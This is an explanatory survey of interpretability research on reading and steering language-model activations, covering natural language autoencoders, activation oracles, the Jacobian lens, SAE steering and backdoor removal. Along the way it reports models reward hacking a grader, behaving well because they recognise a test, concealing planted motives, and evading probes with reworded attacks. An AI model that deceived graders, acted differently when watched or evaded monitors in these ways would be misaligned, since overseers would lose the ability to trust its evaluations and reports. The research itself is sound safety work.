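One reason to monitor activations is that other kinds of monitoring may be getting weaker. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, developers will have to monitor those too.

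Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, a line of work that includes its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Probes also miss attacks. The rolling attention probe that DeepMind selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. Attackers can adapt to a monitor and evade it, and so can a model whose training rewards it for avoiding detection.

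## Reading what a model does not say

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has chosen in advance. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview did something that few people would have thought to probe for. The instructions ruled out macros in a script, but the model used one anyway and added a line that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Nothing it wrote explained the line. A developer could build a probe for this trick, but would first have to find out what the model was representing when it wrote that line.

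An SAE can help, but an investigator still has to work out what its active features mean in combination. Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In the macro case, such descriptions mentioned a grader who would check the script and presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

Cases like this will become more common if newer models keep writing down less of their reasoning. Even long written reasoning can be a poor record of how a model reaches its answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that a model's activations sometimes already contain its final answer while it is still writing out steps. Stopping the model early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

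### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they study. The original stays unchanged and only supplies activations, all from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.

One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, and insert the activation into the prompt where a token's list of numbers would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. It never receives the text that the original model was processing.

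The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the verbalizer's description, and a final linear step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation. The two copies form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which compresses an activation into a few sentences rather than the few feature values that an SAE produces.

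Training tries to make the rebuilding error small:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A system that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones miss by 0.15 on average, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

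Training has two stages, because an unprepared copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives a late-layer activation in place of a token. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

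In the second stage, the two copies train together on the rebuilding error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because the error can't be traced back through a choice of words. If it writes two descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor's error is 0.30 with the first and 0.10 with the second, training makes wording like the second more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the style learned in the first stage helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

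### What a good reconstruction proves

The loss has no term for truth or readability, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the first stage, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To look for a subtler code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also lower the loss by quoting the original text. It sometimes quotes sentences, but its descriptions are too short to reproduce the long contexts used in training.

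*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a perfectly readable description of an activation can still contain false claims. For example, a description might claim that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be all that the reconstructor needs to locate the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, training rewards it for moving the rebuilt vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

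The available measurements mostly support this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is encouraging. But deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the small open model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Scores on all their tests of usefulness improved sharply over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at showing how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

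So a high FVE doesn't show that a description is accurate. To check that, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on the reconstructor.

### Russian answers to English questions

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one transcript with a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The user's mention of vodka wasn't needed to trigger the reply. The descriptions already referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

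Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer was not just naming foreign languages at random.

The researchers guessed that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A model trained on such pairs would learn to search English prompts for hints of another language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

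It is less clear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to Claude Opus without mentioning its cause, and Opus could guess that faulty data was responsible. It could also guess the cause in the other three published case studies they examined. Guessing is easier when the problem is known to have a simple answer, and the NLA's descriptions did give investigators a reason to check this explanation early. Still, the case is better evidence that NLA readings can be right than that they were needed to find the cause.

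### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests often place a model in an invented situation. In one of Anthropic's, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model will blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well only when it represents its situation as a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

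To measure this, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and obtained a description for each. Another model checked the descriptions and flagged the transcript if at least one referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. It flagged under 1% of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. Across 16 evaluations, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

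These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged, because each transcript has 50 descriptions. The method can also miss a lot. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA measure detected that suspicion, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

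Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was being tested. Asking it afterwards might prompt it to work out that it had been in a test, and its answer might not be honest. The researchers instead changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. They compared tests with real use. They also steered the model towards or away from representing its situation as a test, and the NLA measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

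These checks show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this could be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, rather than a belief about being tested. The descriptions for SWE-bench sometimes included the benchmark's name, which suggests that recognising a familiar format is at least part of it. A developer who wants to know whether test results carry over to real use may care less about this distinction than about whether the model's behaviour depends on whatever the descriptions track.

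### Finding a planted motive

Researchers can train a hidden motive into a model and ask an investigator to find it, so that they have a known answer to check the findings against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The investigator, an automated agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models.

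The agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned known biases of reward models. SAE features revealed individual habits, including adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

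That is a real gain, although the agent still failed more than five times out of six. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer of this model represented reward-model biases, and they trained the NLA there. NLAs from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the early training data that contained the invented study, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

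Behaviour that nobody planted seems to be harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested which changes to the prompt would stop them. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error almost disappeared. They then asked another language model to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour. Predictions made with an NLA, an activation oracle (a related tool that answers questions about activations) or an SAE were no better than those made from the transcript alone.

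The researchers offer a plausible reason for the difference. A planted motive stands out because it shows up as a concept that is not in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the tools describe both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour. This is a reason to doubt NLAs when they seem to explain why a model did something, though the experiment doesn't test whether they can detect an unspoken suspicion or intention.

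### Confabulation and how to read around it

NLAs often write fluent but false details, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. The false details are usually related to the real subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about specific names or quotations.

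They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read for themes, trust repeated claims more than isolated ones, check factual claims against the original text, and confirm important conclusions by another method. But all the evidence for these rules comes from claims about the text. A claim about what the model intends can't be checked against the text, and a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token.

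In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer and not earlier, so the researchers did not conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces which features contribute to an output confirmed that the model had computed its own answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's. In other cases, the researchers edited a description, used the result to steer the model, and saw its answers change.

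Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding claims that another model could verify and penalizing those it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially when they did this for the last 50 steps of training. Doing it throughout training also reduced false claims, but largely because the descriptions became vague.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering every token of a 2,000-token answer means generating a million tokens. NLAs are therefore practical for auditing selected passages, but they need far too much compute for the kind of monitoring that probes do.

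### Asking questions, or listing words

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A user supplies activations and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation.

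In one test, the researchers used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve such models, and the NLAs' descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The models never wrote the word, which partly answers the suspicion that these tools merely recover the text being processed. The NLAs had been trained on the original models, not the secret-keeping versions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also found that an NLA usually still works after the model it was trained on is lightly retrained. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model tested.

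A question lets the investigator ask directly about what they want to know, but the answer may be a guess. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian may say yes because that is plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being prompted. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question shifted an oracle's scores by up to ten percentage points. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle invented answers to arithmetic problems. When given activations from just before a model chose between answers A and B, the oracle predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

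The Jacobian lens produces a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic researchers calculate it. They measure how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the model's final activations, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging this over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J for each layer:

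word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, "norm" rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model normally uses to score its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top of the list shows which words the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. When a prompt asks how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the list includes "spider", though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

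The lens also provides evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed a version of the blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the lens's top words before the model had written anything. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for about two dozen such words from its activations. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Removing so many directions might have had other effects, and in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. But the result suggests that the model had avoided blackmail partly because it treated the scenario as unreal.

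The lens only ranks words, so its output can't contain a made-up explanation, but a person still has to interpret the list. It works only with concepts that fit in a single token, and any small set of its word directions captures at most 10% of the variance in activations. It may also not work on every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens, an older method that skips the matrix J and applies W directly. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are small and old, so the result doesn't refute the findings on Claude, but it is a reason not to assume that correcting with J helps in every model.

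### What activations reveal about the user

A model's activations also contain information about the person writing to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions mention traits such as gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation. Activation oracles can recover such traits even when a model denies knowing them. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to tailor their answers to a user of one gender and to deny this when asked. One version of the oracle identified the gender correctly 91% of the time, but the next-best training setting reached only 65%.

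Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts by writers in three age groups and English essays by writers with nine native languages. They removed every text that stated or directly implied the writer's age group or native language. Qwen3-8B then guessed these either from the text itself or from NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text. Its guesses were more accurate from the descriptions with almost every wording of the question. Its activations therefore held information about the writer that it did not use when guessing from the text.

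Someone who uses an NLA to look for dangerous intentions in real conversations may therefore also learn things that users never disclosed about themselves. But this doesn't always require access to activations. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the texts, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either the texts or the descriptions.

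## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. Anthropic did this when it replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern.

Steering edits a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing the answer, and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. By comparison, prompting changes the input text, fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, and filtering checks the finished answer and blocks or rewrites it. Behaviour added by fine-tuning stays until someone trains the model again, whereas an operator can turn steering on for one request, or even one token, and off for the next. The edit doesn't appear in the conversation, though its effect on the answer may be obvious.

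### Adding, clamping and projecting

The simplest edit adds a fixed direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A negative α steers away from the concept. The vector can be a difference between two averages, a probe's direction, a column of an SAE's decoder or the output direction of a single neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single-neuron directions steer about as well as trained methods.

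Clamping forces an SAE feature to a chosen value a. If the operator adds the reconstruction error back, the rest of the activation stays the same, and the edit reduces to

x′ = x + (a − f)d

where f is the value the model had computed for the feature and d is its decoder direction. In the toy example, the activation is (2, 1, 0), the feature reads 1.5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Clamping it to 6 adds 4.5 times the direction, or (2.7, 3.6, 0), and the next layer receives (4.7, 4.6, 0).

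Adding the same direction with a strength of 4.5 would have given the same result here, but not elsewhere. At the activation (0.5, 0, 0), where the feature's value is zero, addition gives (3.2, 3.6, 0) and clamping gives (4.1, 4.8, 0). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas clamping raises the feature most where it is weakest and would lower it if its value were already 8. Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of clamping in May 2024, when it let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped to a high value. This version, called "Golden Gate Claude", mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject.

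The third edit projects a direction out:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

The toy activation has a component of 2.0 along the feature's direction. Projection subtracts that component, (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has no component in that direction. Clamping the feature to zero would have left a component of 0.5 because of the SAE's bias. Projection is more thorough, but it also removes a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with this one.

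### Layer, tokens and strength

An operator steering with a direction must choose where to apply it and how strongly. An edit in an early layer can influence many later layers, but those layers may also cancel it. An edit in one of the last layers can influence little except the next word.

Features in deeper layers also tend to need stronger steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 needed more than the strongest setting available, compared with 46% at layer 36.

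Practical considerations often determine which layer researchers steer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at its sixth layer because their sparse autoencoder had a much lower training loss there than at other layers.

Many experiments edit the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer. Because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, an edit to the prompt's activations also affects everything the model writes. Editing activations only at the answer's tokens does not change how the model processes the prompt.

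Strength is the hardest setting to get right. In the toy example, clamping the feature to 6 lengthened the activation from 2.2 to 6.6 but didn't change the part at right angles to the feature, (0.8, −0.6, 0). Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so after clamping, that part is only 15% of the rescaled length instead of 45%. Later layers therefore receive a much weaker version of whatever it encodes, which may be the subject of the sentence or the user's question.

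In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used a feature for hair to steer Gemma 2 as it continued a sentence beginning "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes and didn't mention hair. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it wrote the word "hair" again and again.

The useful range differs between features, so researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tried 14 for each concept. With every method, increasing the strength made the answers follow the user's instruction less well. At later layers, it mostly kept making the concept more prominent in the answers, but at earlier layers the concept faded again once the strength was too high. Letting the strength vary with the input helps a little. On commonsense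 and maths questions, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.96% with adaptive strength and 83.04% with fixed strength.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench is also the standard comparison between steering and its alternatives. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope's SAEs and gave the trainable methods up to 144 examples of each. They then tested how well each method could get the concept into Gemma 2's answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

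A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. An answer that talks at length about the concept but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

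The table shows scores averaged over two layers in each of two models. It also gives each method's AUROC on a separate test of detecting the concept in a text. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute and trains small additions to the weights, while LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

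| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly performed best, and its lead was largest on the bigger model, which follows instructions better. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it also works by changing activations. The result is therefore stronger evidence against editing activations along one simple direction than against editing them in general.

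Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the test also favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow instructions, such as one to mention baseball. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the test's concepts, which come from SAE labels and are often very narrow. A method that is poor at inserting an odd topic into an unrelated answer might still be good at changing a model's tone or honesty.

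### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe had almost the best detection score but the worst steering score in the table. Choosing an SAE feature by how well it detected the concept, instead of by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

A direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly, partly for geometric reasons. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation of two numbers, and an unrelated property, such as the formality of the text, adds (1, 1) in varying amounts. The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero and formality can't affect the reading. But (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1), so adding it to an activation strengthens the concept by 2 and also makes the text less formal by 1. Training a probe favors directions that cancel unrelated properties,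 and steering with such a direction changes those properties too. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs, whose encoder directions are used for detection and whose decoder directions are the more natural choice for steering.

That explanation is incomplete, since AxBench already steered with decoder directions. A feature may also record something about the input that later layers hardly use to predict the next word. Arad and colleagues describe a feature at layer 8 that responds strongly to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

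### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues therefore score a feature by what happens when they amplify it. They first list the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours, using the logit lens. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with and without the feature amplified, and calculate for each run

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. Their input score measures something else: how often the tokens that activate a feature are on the same list. On that measure "primary" scored 0.82 and hair scored zero.

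Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Most features in the first half of the model had high input scores but output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. This gives some reason to steer in later layers, though a late feature may need a very large push. Within those layers, the output score still helped to separate good features from bad ones.

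On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered features with the scores Wu and colleagues published, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered features scored much higher than that, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. If a concept's only feature fails the filter, the operator has no feature to steer with. The output score also depends on a list of tokens, so it may undervalue features for tone or attitude, which don't favour particular words.

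Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with clearer features are better for steering on average. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the common test of how well a feature's description predicts when the feature is active. They measured steering with AxBench's method, using 100 concepts per SAE.

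Kendall's coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. It would be 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair also steered better, −1 if it always steered worse, and 0 if there were no relation. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

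Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. In the setting that worked best, they measured confidence as −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely token. For example, if amplifying a feature raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, −log p falls from 0.69 to 0.11. A feature became a candidate if amplifying it caused a large change in either direction.

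| Selection of features | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score. This is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. In a direct comparison, the new method's scores are 13% to 41% higher. These scores may also somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers tested several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE.

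Among the selected features, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study compares whole SAEs, so an individual feature with a clear label might still steer better than one with a vague label. But the result is evidence against picking an SAE for its readable features and assuming that it will also give good control.

Other ways of ranking features have the same problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, perhaps partly because an SAE can split a concept across several features. Features with directions close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so a short list of the top-ranked features can leave out useful ones.

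### Newer methods

Better feature selection has made steering with SAEs about as effective as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled SAE features with users' tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA's published score on AxBench, but not to prompting's. The comparison slightly favours the SAEs, because Wu and colleagues sampled AxBench's concepts without first checking that each had a good feature.

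Methods that train a steering edit directly have performed better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes an edit trained to imitate how a prompt changes activations. The edit beat both prompting and LoRA on the two parts of AxBench where it was tested, which were layer 20 of each Gemma model. It scored higher because the concept appeared more strongly in the answers, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. Models also followed instructions more accurately with a prompt and steering together than with the prompt alone, though some wrote less coherently.

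In October 2026, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reported another method that beat every other form of activation steering it was compared with, in all 12 settings. Prompting still beat it on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on all three models in tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. This fits the suspicion that AxBench favours prompts, because a topic is easier to request in words than a disposition.

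### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to character traits. The method starts from a written description of a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the difference between its average activations under one kind and under the other.

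The persona vector can be used to monitor or steer a model, but its most original use is during fine-tuning. Flawed training data can push a model towards an unwanted trait, because changing the weights in that direction lowers the training loss. The researchers added the vector to the activations during training and stopped adding it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, changing the weights to produce it lowered the loss by less. This method limited how much the trait grew, and it harmed the model's general ability less than subtracting the vector from the activations after training.

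If training rewards a model for low readings of a trait on an interpretability tool, the model may learn to hide the trait from the tool. The persona method adds a fixed vector and doesn't reward low readings, so the pressure to hide the trait is much less direct. A developer would still want to check for the trait afterwards with another method.

### Side effects

O'Brien and colleagues wanted Phi-3 Mini to refuse more harmful requests. To find a suitable feature, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which SAE features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and picked the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

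The table compares two clamp values against no intervention and against a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The multi-turn attacks lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
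|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model harder to misuse, and it stopped more single harmful prompts than the safety prompt did. But at the higher steering value, the model refused two thirds of harmless prompts and its maths score fell by more than half. It scored 36% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

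The steered model scored lower because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. The researchers found no refusals in its benchmark answers, and on MMLU it picked option C far too often. Amplifying a philosophy feature instead of the refusal feature could lower scores even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a refusal feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

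These experiments used small SAEs, and a larger one might offer a narrower feature with fewer side effects. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest steering only when a classifier finds a prompt suspicious. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary questions, clamping the feature to 10 would lower the average MMLU score by about half a percentage point instead of about ten.

In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found related problems when they steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features connected to social bias. Moderate steering could change the model's answers without much damage, but strong steering reduced its general ability. Steering also had some unintended effects. For example, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also affected the model's scores for age bias. The texts that activated a feature did not reliably predict what steering with it would do, and Arad and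 colleagues cite this result as a reason to select features by their effects.

Steering on a harmless concept can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues showed in *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025).

### Switching off a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a practical worry for people who download altered models. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind their refusals. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and users can't easily tell whether the uploader changed anything else.

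In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used for a probe to detect backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

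The comparison with random directions is essential because a large enough change to the activations in any direction disrupts a model, which may then fail at everything, including carrying out its backdoor. Without that control, the experiment could have looked like a partial success. The experiment is also another example of a direction that helps with detection but not with steering.

A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't normally know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer it from the hidden behaviour. They trained steering vectors to produce that behaviour, using no prompts that contained the trigger, then looked for SAE features with similar directions as clues to the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

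Searching an SAE directly may fail because the SAE may not contain the right feature. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. It also cites a case where SAEs trained on general text failed to find a chat model's refusal direction.

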